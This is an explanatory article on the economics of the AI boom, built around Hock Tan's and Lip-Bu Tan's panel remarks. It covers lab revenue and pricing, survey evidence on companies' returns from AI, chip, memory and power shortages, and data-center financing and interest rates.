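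Hock Tan said that much of the labs' business revenue comes from pilot projects, according to Deutscher. If he is right, this risk is greater, because a company can end a pilot much more easily than it can replace software it depends on. Anthropic's customers don't seem to be running small trials. More than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and together they account for 74% of revenue. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, which usually means that someone at the company was persuaded by the pilot. Some may still be experimenting on a large scale, and their spending doesn't show whether they gain from it.

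Investors have so far accepted the risk. On 4 December Anthropic's shares were 45% above their listing price, which values the company at about $2.2 trillion, or roughly 27 times the annualized revenue of $80 billion that Sacra estimates for the end of October. To justify that price, Anthropic would need many years of growth and margins well above those of the third quarter.

### From picks and shovels to models

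Hock Tan claimed more broadly that the chip companies' "picks and shovels" (a phrase from the merchants who sold tools to gold miners) cannot sustain the boom without valuable frontier models. According to Tan and Tan, he expected the future value of AI to lie with the builders of those models, who could "disintermediate" software companies by selling directly to their customers.

The first part is almost a matter of arithmetic, because the people who use AI eventually have to pay enough to cover the cost of the whole supply chain, and most of what they pay for is the work of models.

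Displacing software companies would give the labs a much larger share of that money. Suppose a law firm pays $100 a month for contract-review software, and the software company spends $20 of it on tokens from a lab. If the lab offers its own tool for $70, the firm saves $30 and the lab's revenue rises from $20 to $70. Anthropic has already entered this market with Claude for Legal. Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026, which shows how quickly customers' spending can move to models.

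The case against him starts with competition. If two labs had equally good models, and each spent $4 on computing for a job and charged $10, either could win the other's customers by charging $9, and the other could respond by charging $8. The price cuts would stop near $4, where neither lab would earn anything toward the billions it spent on training. The models would still create a great deal of value, but it would go to customers instead of the labs.

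Real competition isn't that severe, because models differ. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for its Fable 5.1 model as for Sonnet 5.5, presumably because some customers will pay it. But customers do switch. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, Google and Amazon released well-received models this autumn, and Chinese labs offer cheap ones that anyone can download. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic became its competitor, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. A lab that starts competing with its customers may therefore lose some of them to a rival.

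The effect on prices is visible but still small. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, and higher usage added many times that amount.

Expensive computing did more damage. Anthropic names the $5 billion it spent on short-term capacity as the main reason for its third-quarter loss, though not all of that was a premium, since long-term capacity would also have cost something. While computing is scarce, its sellers can take a good part of what customers pay for frontier models. Hock Tan expects the opposite in the long run. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term contracts as new data centers open. That would shift some of the profit back to the lab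 if it has enough customers by then to use the capacity it has ordered.

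## Whether companies are wasting money on AI

The labs earn revenue from companies that buy tokens, and Hock Tan doubted that those companies get their money's worth. According to Tan and Tan, Hock Tan said that "most companies out there cannot find any return on investment" and that "people are just wasting money, spending tokens, trying to understand" AI. He accepted that most companies have adopted AI in some form, but he called their uses "subtle" and said they don't necessarily raise productivity.

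He made this point by comparison with the child who spends $10 at an arcade and learns nothing. Osmonbekov pointed out the pun, since arcade machines run on tokens too.

The comparison combines three claims: companies get no return from AI, most of their spending goes on trying it out, and the trials teach them nothing. Any of these could be true without the others. A company that loses $50,000 on a trial has had no return yet, but it may have learned which jobs AI can do. A company that uses AI every day for routine work isn't experimenting, but it may still lose money if its staff have to correct every answer.

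### The 95% figure

The best-known evidence that companies get no return on AI comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 study by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It reported that 95% of business pilots had produced no measurable return. The group interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

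Critics found many flaws in Project NANDA's report. The sample was small, and the results came from interviews rather than company accounts. Pilots had about six months to show an effect, a short time for a large company to change how it works. Project NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, and its report recommended agents that learn as the remedy.

The 95% figure also depends on which organizations one counts. About 60% of all the organizations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into regular use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot reached regular use. More organizations, about 40%, reported deploying a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

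Even if 95% of AI pilots do fail, that wouldn't prove companies are wasting money. Suppose a company runs 20 pilots at $50,000 each. Nineteen fail, and the last one saves $600,000 a year for three years. The company has spent $1 million and saved $1.8 million, an ROI of 80%. It would have wasted money if all 20 had failed, or if the one success had saved less than $1 million.

### What executives reported

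Central banks have since surveyed far more companies, questioning nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but that nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance executives at American companies near the end of 2025. They worked out the gain in productivity from two of each executive's answers:

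AI's effect on productivity = its effect on revenue − its effect on employment

A company that credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer employees therefore has a gain of 1.5%.

The Bank of England has a more recent figure from its Decision Maker Panel, a regular survey of British businesses. Heaton's *Half a per cent in three years* (2026) illustrates it with a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago and now handles about one more because of AI. The table shows this figure alongside those from the other two surveys. The four-country average comes from NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

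| Survey | Respondents | Average gain so far | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 0.29% over three years | 1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US finance executives | 0.6% in 2025 | 1.8% in 2026 |
| Bank of England, reported by Heaton | British businesses | About 0.5% over three years | Not given |

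If nine in ten executives see no effect, Hock Tan was close to the truth about "most companies". But a small average gain doesn't mean a poor return, because most companies also spend very little. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the median company with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger company expected to spend $258. If a company has sales of $200,000 per employee, a gain of 0.6% adds $1,200 per employee. The company would cover a budget of $357 per employee if it kept 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit. The comparison is rough because the average gain and the median budget may describe quite different companies.

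The finance executives' estimates are also imprecise, because they chose from bands such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%. If executives at one company in five pick that band for revenue and the rest report no change, the average is 0.6%. The average can therefore be positive even if most companies gain nothing.

Company accounts haven't shown whether spending on AI is wasted. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers 2016 to 2025, large American companies that had gone further with AI didn't consistently have higher revenue per employee. The paper's explanation is that either the gains have yet to arrive or, outside the technology industry, companies with less productive workers were more attracted to AI in the first place. Executives are much more positive when they speak to shareholders. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by Fortune (2026), 374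 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI on earnings calls in the year to September 2025, and most described its effects as entirely positive.

National statistics show little benefit from AI so far. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that AI has begun to raise American productivity slightly. "If you squint, you can see signs of it," he writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), but he calls them "debatable and not large". The spending on data centers and their equipment is much easier to see, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP.

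Two studies from the Federal Reserve System are equally cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed found that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but that this explains little of the national increase.

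### Time saved at work

Studies of individual workers have found much larger effects. Gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces, according to a review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

These results fit the company surveys better than they seem to, because people use AI for only a small part of the week. In a separate survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about 3,000 American employees used AI for an average of around 1.8 hours a week. If AI makes people 15% to 30% more productive during that time, it saves them 16 to 32 minutes, or 0.7% to 1.4% of a 40-hour week. Some of that time won't turn into extra sales, so one would expect a gain of about half a percent.

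Checking AI's output offsets part of its benefit. In a June 2026 European Central Bank survey, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work and 47% said it improved quality (EconoTimes, *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*, 2026). Those who didn't get more done most often blamed the extra time they spent on review.

Software development offers some of the best evidence against Hock Tan, though an early result pointed the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 randomized trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, perhaps because they were still learning to use them. The programmers believed that AI had made them faster, which is a reason to be careful with every survey in this section. The trial had only 16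 participants and tested tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

A later study by Chen and Stratton used records of 200 million work events at companies around the world between 2021 and 2025, along with when each company adopted GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two AI coding tools. According to the summary in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), they found moderate gains in coding activity and completed tasks, and no loss of quality. Completed tasks are a better measure than programmers' impressions, but a company that finishes more features profits only if customers pay for them or if it needs fewer programmers.

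The same review covers a study of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024 that came closer to measuring business results. It combined an investment survey with company accounts and found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by about 4%. The gains were concentrated in large firms and came from more capital per worker, so some of the gains would have had to go toward paying for that capital. Much of the period was before companies had generative AI.

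### One company's token budget

The same AI tool can make or lose money for a company. In a hypothetical example, a company gives each of its 100 analysts $3,000 a year to spend on tokens, and an hour of an analyst's time costs it $60 in wages and benefits. AI saves each analyst two hours a week, but checking the results takes half an hour. The net saving is an hour and a half a week, or 69 hours over 46 working weeks.

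ROI = (hours saved × share put to use × value of an hour − token cost) / token cost

If the company puts all 69 hours to use, they are worth $4,140 per analyst and the ROI is 38%. If it uses only 60% of them, they are worth $2,484 and the ROI is −17%. Across all 100 analysts, the company gains $114,000 in the first case and loses $51,600 in the second, even though the model, its price and the analysts' skill are the same.

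The break-even point follows from the same figures:

break-even hours = token cost / (share put to use × value of an hour)

To justify the spending on AI, an analyst has to save 50 hours a year, or a little over an hour a week, if the company uses all the time saved. If the company uses only 60% of it, the analyst has to save 83 hours, which is more than AI saves in this example. Estimates based on hours saved can therefore be too optimistic. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some data is based on the assumption that people put all the time they save to productive use.

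The value of each hour saved matters just as much. A consultancy that can bill clients $200 for each extra hour breaks even at 15 hours a year, but an office where the analysts have nothing else to do never does. At the median large company's budget of $258, an analyst whose time is worth $60 an hour has to save only 4.3 hours a year to break even.

The calculation leaves out benefits other than time, so a company that counts only its analysts' hours could cancel a tool that was winning it customers. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were mainly associated with better products and with reaching or serving customers more effectively, and had no clear association with cutting labor costs.

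### How much of it is experimental

Most companies use AI lightly. Only about 18% of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), although 41% of people in another survey reported using generative AI for work. Yotzov and colleagues put adoption among American firms at 78%, so estimates depend heavily on the question and on who is asked. In Germany, a Bundesbank survey found that 68% of companies used generative AI or planned to by the end of the year, but only 7% used it on a large scale (EconoTimes, *German companies lag in large-scale AI use, BIS publication says*, 2026).

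Much of the light use of AI is probably routine work, such as drafting an office's letters, rather than experimenting. Generating text was the most common application in the four-country survey, at 41% of firms. If an office is wasting money on a chatbot subscription for its letters, the amounts are small.

About 30% of the large firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey planned to spend more than $1 million on AI in 2026, and Anthropic gets most of its revenue from big customers. If the heavy users are the ones that have found a return, most of the money spent on AI may not be wasted, even if Hock Tan is right about most companies.

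Some heavy users have doubts as well. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said the company's AI spending was becoming "harder to justify", according to TechRadar's *The cost of being half-hearted in AI*. In June, *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs* (Martindale, 2026) reported on leaked audio from a consulting firm, in which a speaker described leaders still asking "whether they're getting value from what we're spending". A company that rewards its staff for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, is rewarding them for running up costs, which is the closest example in the record to Hock Tan's arcade.

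His claim that experiments teach nothing has the least support. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending ninefold, which counts against it but doesn't disprove it, because companies can keep buying without learning anything. Some may do so because they are afraid of falling behind. The increase also doesn't measure what share of customers renewed.

DBS, the bank that hosted the panel, would also disagree with him. It estimates that it gained S$1 billion from data analytics and AI in 2025, an average of about S$2.3 million per use. It presumably tried many of these uses on a small scale first. But the estimate is the bank's own, includes older kinds of data analysis, and would have to be compared with the cost to show a return.

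### Late returns or none

New technology has often taken years to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", but computers raised American productivity growth in the late 1990s. Electric power was also slow to raise productivity. Early factories ran their machines by belts from one large central engine, and electricity allowed a different layout. Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the Senate banking committee that manufacturers benefited only if they were willing to redesign the factory.

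Economists call the resulting pattern a J-curve because measured productivity falls before it rises. Suppose a company of 100 people produces $20 million a year and assigns five of them to rebuild its work around AI. In the first year, output drops to $19 million while the wage bill stays the same, so productivity falls by 5%. The accounts for that year would look the same if the five people's work had been wasted. If the new methods then let all 100 people produce 10% more, output rises to $22 million a year and the company makes up the lost $1 million in six months.

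Furman thinks companies are at different points on this curve. He told 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that some are temporarily less productive because they hired many people to work out how to use AI. He said most haven't used it seriously yet, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and made large gains. On this view, Hock Tan described the first group accurately but was wrong to treat its losses as permanent.

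The finance executives' answers also point to a lag. When asked directly about output per worker, they said AI had raised it by about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones in 2025, around three times the gains implied by their revenue and staffing figures. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that work speeds up before revenue rises. The executives may instead have overestimated the benefit, as METR's programmers did.

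Some economists believe the wait for productivity gains is ending. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). In March, Imas also saw signs of AI's effect in newly revised national data (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

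Others see no payoff from AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that the growth of 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and equipment can't explain. By his calculation, that measure had turned negative in 2026. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, recalls that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, doubted in 2024 that the tasks AI was then meant to perform could add up to very large gains for the economy. Models have improved enormously since then, which weakens Acemoglu's argument, but Mihov's figures are recent.

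The lag argument can be used to excuse any result unless someone says when the gains should arrive. Analysts interviewed for The Business Times's follow-up on 26 October, *AI spending needs real productivity gains to sustain boom* (Lim, 2026), thought the boom needed viable uses and tangible improvements in productivity to last. One reason, quoted in the headline, is that "you buy more picks and shovels because you keep hitting gold." A company can wait several years for gains if its first trials were cheap, but it will find the wait harder to defend as its token bill grows.

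Before any profit appears, managers can look for signs that the benefits of AI are only delayed. The cost of each finished job, including tokens and the time staff spend checking the work, should fall from one quarter to the next. Some trials should lead to regular use and others should be cancelled, and the company should be changing who does what. If the token bill rises while people work as before, waste is a better explanation than delay. Comparing similar teams with and without the tools would be more reliable than asking people whether they feel faster.

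For the economy as a whole, Hock Tan's remark can be tested against the finance executives' forecast for 2026. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.8% that year, up from 0.6% in 2025. If they report a gain near 1.8%, Tan will have mistaken an early stage for a failure. Another gain of 0.6% would suggest that their companies are still spending on AI without getting the gains they expected.

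## How long chips, memory and power will stay scarce

Companies may be unsure what they gain from AI, but they and the labs together still want more computing than the industry can supply. Hock Tan expected the shortage to last until 2029 or even 2030, although memory supply might ease in about a year and wafer supply in 2028 or 2029. He gave no date for electricity, which depends on new power and grid projects, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Vd:ar pekar ut en möjlig flaskhals i AI-boomen*.

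### Who said "two to three years"

Lip-Bu Tan forecast that hardware would stay scarce for two to three years, though some reports after the panel credited both chief executives with the forecast. Osmonbekov, citing Bloomberg, attributes it to him alone, as do 박 and the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *英特尔CEO陈立武：未来两到三年AI硬件将持续短缺*. 郑 and 龙 report a slightly different statement from him, that the industry was unlikely to slow much over the same period.

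Several people mixed up the two men's forecasts. In the comment that MarketWatch published, Privorotsky combined Lip-Bu Tan's period with Hock Tan's end date and attributed the combined forecast to both companies. 李 described both men as optimistic about the next two to three years before giving each man's forecast. 联合早报 opens with two or three years of severe shortage without naming anyone, but later reports Hock Tan's comments about the next two years and about 2029 or 2030.

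The technology site btw.media had earlier made a similar mistake and had to correct an article that credited Hock Tan with a warning in March about the limits of TSMC's capacity. The warning came from Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at Broadcom.

The two forecasts are compatible. Two to three years from the panel is October 2028 to October 2029. Hock Tan expects the wafer shortage to ease at about that time, and he expects there to be enough computing overall a little later.

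### From wafer to finished chip

Factories make advanced chips on wafers 30 centimeters across. They build circuits on each wafer layer by layer, in hundreds of steps over several months, and then cut it into pieces called dies. One wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI processors, and some will be faulty. If 20 fail, the wafer yields 40 working dies. If engineers reduce the failures to 10, it yields 50, and the factory gets 25% more processors without buying another machine.

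Beyond that, more output requires more factories. According to the trade publication Capacity, Ramachandran said that until a few years ago he would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite". By March he saw it as a limit that had "choked the supply chain in 2026", though TSMC was expanding into 2027.

TSMC said in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build, btw.media reports. The company has to put up a building with almost dust-free air, wait for the machines (only ASML makes the ones that print the finest patterns) and then adjust the process until enough chips work. A factory begun on the day of the panel would open between late 2028 and late 2029. Tan's date for wafers is about what one would expect if the factories already under construction can't meet demand.

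A processor also needs memory to hold the model. Generating a token means reading a large part of the model from memory, so the processor sits idle if the data arrives slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait. It is a stack of memory dies, connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires, that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and they also make the memory in phones and laptops. When they use more of their wafers for HBM, they have fewer left for other memory.

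Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. A packaging plant mounts both on a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry, then fixes the assembly to a substrate. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS. The work needs its own plants and equipment, so a company can have enough processors and HBM and still be unable to combine them. IT之家 listed packaging among the parts still in short supply in October, but reports of the panel include no estimate from Hock Tan of when that might change.

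Cheaper parts can delay a data center too. Optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between racks of chips. Ramachandran said that suppliers of the transceivers' circuit boards used to deliver in about six weeks and now took about six months. Lasers were also scarce.

### Chips that nobody can switch on

A finished AI chip is useless without a site that has power. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a data center with 500,000 of them needs a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The developer has to find land, get permits, buy transformers and secure a grid connection, which may depend on new transmission lines. Any of these steps can take longer than getting the chips.

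Chips lose value while they sit idle without power. If $10 billion of chips have a useful life of five years, their owner loses $1 billion of that value every six months. A buyer who expects a delay will therefore try to postpone the order. A chip company can then mistake a shortage of power for weak demand, even though its customers would take the chips if they could run them.

This was already a concern when the panel met. On 7 October, 李 warned in a headline that some American data centers could install racks of chips but not power them, calling this a "tail risk" (an unlikely but severe danger) for makers of custom chips, memory and optical parts. Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel before Lip-Bu Tan, said energy was the only real limit on AI, according to The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’*.

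### How memory can become plentiful first

Each working AI chip needs a processor, HBM, packaging and power, so the scarcest of the four sets the total:

chips in use = the smallest of (processors, memory, packaging, powered sites)

The table applies this to three hypothetical years. Each supply figure is the number of AI chips, in millions, that the available amount of that part could support.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
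|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| Memory | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| Packaging | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Powered sites | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| **Chips in use** | **7** | **9** | **13** |
| Chips that customers want | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Shortfall | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the first year, memory limits the supply of computing. By the second year there is enough memory for 12 million chips but enough power for only 9 million, so memory makers have a surplus and may have to cut their prices. Meanwhile, the shortage of computing has grown from 3 million chips to 5 million. In the same way, Hock Tan's forecasts for memory and for computing as a whole can both be right.

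### Memory, wafers and power since the forecast

Hock Tan's date for memory is the most doubtful. In February, Lip-Bu Tan expected the memory shortage to last until around 2028, according to GMT8 Press' *Intel CEO says chip shortage may last until 2028* (2026). Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent company, expected memory to stay tight until at least 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Broadcom’s AI Chip Guidance Raises APAC Supply-Chain Questions*. SK Hynix planned to double its wafer capacity within five years, which is only about 15% a year at a steady pace. Memory prices had been rising for months when the panel met, IT之家 reported.

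The two men may disagree partly because Broadcom buys memory and SK Hynix sells it, and a seller's shares benefit if investors believe that scarcity will last. Broadcom also has better access than most buyers. In March it told investors that it had secured enough advanced wafers, HBM and substrates through 2028, btw.media reports. *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*, Reuters' short item from the panel, published by KSL, reports Hock Tan saying that Broadcom was overcoming its own wafer and memory shortages. The memory shortage could plausibly end in late 2027 for Broadcom, but that looks early for the market as a whole. Micron's results on 17 December should give a better idea of whether prices are still rising.

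The wafer forecast has more support. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, warned in June that supply would fall short of AI demand for years, according to The Business Times' *TSMC CEO warns chip supply won’t meet AI-fuelled demand for years* (2026). TSMC was adding factories outside Taiwan and expected its sales to grow more than 30% in 2026. Hock Tan presumably knows TSMC's plans well, since it made about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom's contract manufacturers produced in the first half of Broadcom's fiscal year. But reserved capacity doesn't remove the risk. Broadcom warns investors that TSMC could raise prices or put other customers first.

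Nvidia's results are the best recent evidence on demand. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, its revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. About $107.6 billion of that came from data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). Customers were clearly still buying at the time of the panel. The results also show how fast supply can grow during a shortage, although the revenue figures don't separate the effect of selling more chips from that of higher prices.

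Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data center computing sales to China. That would be 12% growth, down from 20%. Four quarters at that rate would still compound to almost 60% in a year. The slowdown could mean that Nvidia can't get enough parts, that demand is cooling or that its managers forecast less than they expect to deliver, so it is weak evidence of when the shortage will end.

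Intel's shortage shows how a forecast made part by part can miss a part that becomes scarce later. Central processing units weren't among the bottlenecks that Hock Tan listed, yet Deutscher reports that Intel can fill only half its orders for them. The cause is a change in how people use AI. Lip-Bu Tan said when discussing Intel's second-quarter results that systems for training models used to have one central processor for every eight GPUs, but that the ratio had become one for every four. At that ratio, a data center with 100,000 GPUs would need 25,000 central processors instead of 12,500. Revenue at Intel's data center and AI division rose 59% that quarter. A further change in how models work could make another part scarce before 2030, even if every factory now planned opens on time.

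### Slower adoption or slower progress

Hock Tan acknowledged on the panel that demand could slow if frontier models spread more slowly or can't keep improving exponentially. If they spread quickly, he expected the need for computing to keep growing exponentially over the next five years, according to 联合早报. Demand might slow even if models keep making steady but smaller gains, because labs would have less reason to buy several times as much computing for each new model.

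Small changes in growth make a large difference to the date. If demand is D and supply is S today, and they grow at yearly rates d and s, supply catches up after

years = ln(D / S) / ln((1 + s) / (1 + d))

Suppose customers want 30% more computing than exists and supply grows by 40% a year. If demand grows by 30% a year, the shortage lasts about three and a half years, until spring 2030. At 20%, it ends after 1.7 years, in mid-2028. At 40% or more, supply never catches up. Hock Tan's "2029 or even 2030" is therefore mostly a forecast of demand, and he can't know demand as well as he knows TSMC's building plans.

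Evidence on adoption since the panel is mixed. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, but OpenAI's was flat in October and November. Labs lease computing capacity long before they know how much their customers will use, so a slowdown could take a year or more to reach the chip companies.

### When customers order too much

The formula also needs a figure for today's demand, but chip companies see only orders, which can be much higher than what customers need during a shortage. Suppose customers need 1,000 processors and a supplier can make 900. Each customer expects to receive only part of what it asks for, so each orders 80% more than it needs. Orders rise to 1,800 and the supplier can fill only half of them, although the true shortfall is 10%. When the supplier expands to 1,000, everyone has enough and customers drop the extra orders, so the order book shrinks by 44% even though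 they use no fewer processors.

Intel's figure could reflect duplicate orders, or customers could really need twice as many processors. If Intel builds a factory to fill duplicate orders, those orders will disappear around the time it opens.

The memory industry went through something similar after the pandemic. Manufacturers of phones, computers and servers had struggled to get parts in 2020 and 2021, so many stockpiled them. When their own sales weakened in 2022, they used up those stockpiles instead of buying more. Micron's revenue fell by half, from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, mostly because prices collapsed. Sales of phones and computers fell far less.

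AI chips are harder to hoard than ordinary memory, since they cost far more and lose value quickly. Long contracts also make orders harder to cancel, but they don't improve the customer's forecast. Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical parts, reported that some products were sold out five years ahead, according to The Next Web, so its customers have to guess how much computing they will need in the early 2030s. Meta, one of the largest buyers of AI chips, already plans to sell some excess computing. It may have bought too much, or it may see a good price for capacity it can spare for now.

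Rentals measure need better than orders do. A company may order the same chips from three suppliers and later cancel two of the orders, but it has little reason to rent the same computing three times. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter is therefore stronger evidence of a real shortage than Intel's order book, at least for the months Anthropic was paying.

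## Whether capital is now the tightest limit

Hock Tan said on the panel that a lack of capital "might be the biggest constraint" on AI, ahead of memory, chips and electricity, according to Osmonbekov, who cites CNBC. Lip-Bu Tan agreed. According to 龙, he said that the challenge ahead was capital and its cost, and that people would need to see a return over the longer run.

龙 also reports Hock Tan as saying that capital is the biggest constraint, while 金融界 keeps the "might" in that sentence. Without "might", the remark describes October 2026, but with it he could have been making a forecast, which fits better with the rest of what he said. He expected memory, wafers and power to become easier to get while demand kept growing, in which case money could become the main obstacle even if it wasn't one yet.

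### What a capital limit would look like

Capital is the limit when a project has customers, chips and a site with power, but its owner can't build it because financing is too expensive or unavailable. 박 explains that the chip industry's growth would then slow even if factories could make enough chips, because the companies that want them couldn't raise the money to buy them.

A project can fail to get funding for two reasons. Lenders may have no money to spare, perhaps because they have already lent AI companies as much as their rules allow. Or they may have plenty but doubt that a particular data center will earn enough to repay them. Only the first is strictly a shortage of capital. More money wouldn't solve the second, because the problem is the expected return, which Lip-Bu Tan mentioned at the same time.

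It is hard to tell from a single failed deal whether money is short everywhere or lenders doubt that particular project, but the two should affect interest rates differently. A general shortage would make it hard for even a borrower with an excellent customer to get a loan. If lenders doubt some projects more than others, the safe ones will borrow easily and the rest will pay far higher rates.

### Where the money comes from

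Hyperscalers can pay for data centers with cash from their other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. The usual measure of what they have left is free cash flow:

free cash flow = cash from operations − capital spending

A company that takes in $150 billion from its operations and spends $120 billion on data centers has $30 billion left. If it raises its capital spending by 30% and its other businesses don't grow, it is $6 billion short and has to borrow or run down its savings. Furman estimates spending on American data centers and their equipment at $840 billion a year. Osmonbekov reports that some analysts expect AI capital spending to grow more slowly in 2027, which would ease the pressure on cash but also reduce chip companies' growth.

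A company that needs more than its own cash can sell bonds. Investors lend it money at a stated rate, and it repays them from its general income whether or not the data center succeeds. Bank of America's securities business counted $1.374 trillion of debt issued by AI-related companies, projects and securitizations between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and September 2026, according to 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026). Of that, $635.1 billion came in 2026, which is about $79 billion a month if the count runs to the end of August, compared with $20 billion a month over the previous three years.

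A fourfold increase in lending makes a general shortage of money unlikely, at least up to September. But it means the buildout now depends on lenders far more than it did. The total is for debt issued, not debt still owed, so a company that replaced an old loan with a new one may be counted twice.

Private credit is a newer source of capital. Investment firms such as Apollo and Blackstone collect money from insurers, pension funds and other clients and lend it directly, on terms they negotiate with the borrower. In October, both firms were discussing the loan that Broadcom was arranging for OpenAI's chips. Oracle, which rents out data centers, was talking to Apollo and Goldman Sachs about borrowing for its own chips.

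Some lenders take the chips as security. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion this way against a contract with Meta. With some exceptions, the lenders can't claim CoreWeave's other assets if the loan isn't repaid, so they are relying mainly on Meta to pay its rent. For a separate loan of $2.6 billion, CoreWeave gave its own guarantee and could borrow only 70% of what the GPUs cost. This limit protects the lenders, because the chips can lose 30% of their value before they are worth less than the loan.

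Shareholders are the last source. A company never has to repay them, but each new share leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the business. 龙 reports that Intel sold 210.5 million shares at $95 each in August and raised about $20 billion, $5 billion more than planned.

Share sales matter most to young companies because lenders usually want owners to put their money in first. At CoreWeave's ratio, a company can borrow $70 for every $30 it raises from shareholders, so if it fails to sell $3 billion of shares, it may also lose $7 billion in loans.

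### Interest rates and the life of a chip

The table gives the yearly payment on $50 billion of chips when the owner borrows the whole sum and repays it in equal installments.

| Repayment period | At 7% interest | At 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $12.2bn a year | $13.2bn a year |
| Three years | $19.1bn a year | $20.1bn a year |

Over five years, the higher rate adds $1 billion a year, or 8%, which is enough to stop a project with a thin margin. If the chips bring in $12.7 billion a year after electricity and other running costs, the owner makes $0.5 billion a year at 7% and loses the same amount at 10%. In this example, the customer, chips and site are the same at both rates, so the cost of capital alone decides whether the data center gets built.

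The useful life of the chips matters much more than the interest rate. If the chips earn a good rent for only three years, the owner has to repay the $50 billion loan in three years instead of five, and the annual payment at 7% rises from $12.2 billion to $19.1 billion. A lender would have to charge about 26% on the five-year loan to raise the payment that much. This is because most of each payment is principal, which is $10 billion a year over five years and $16.7 billion over three.

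A three-year-old chip usually still works, but its useful life ends when newer chips do the same job so cheaply that nobody will pay enough to rent it. Rapid progress in chip design therefore hurts anyone who lent against the previous generation of chips, even though the labs welcome it.

Lenders can protect themselves by requiring faster repayment. Cape Fear Advisors found terms of about 4.5 to 4.75 years on equipment loans for which the borrower itself is liable. Those lenders evidently expect either the chips or the borrower's other income to last that long.

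### What lenders charged

The deals that Cape Fear Advisors lists for 2026 show how much the rate depends on who has promised to pay.

| Borrower | Amount | Interest rate | What lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $8.5bn | 7% | Meta's contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $51.3bn | 8.28% | SpaceX's own credit |
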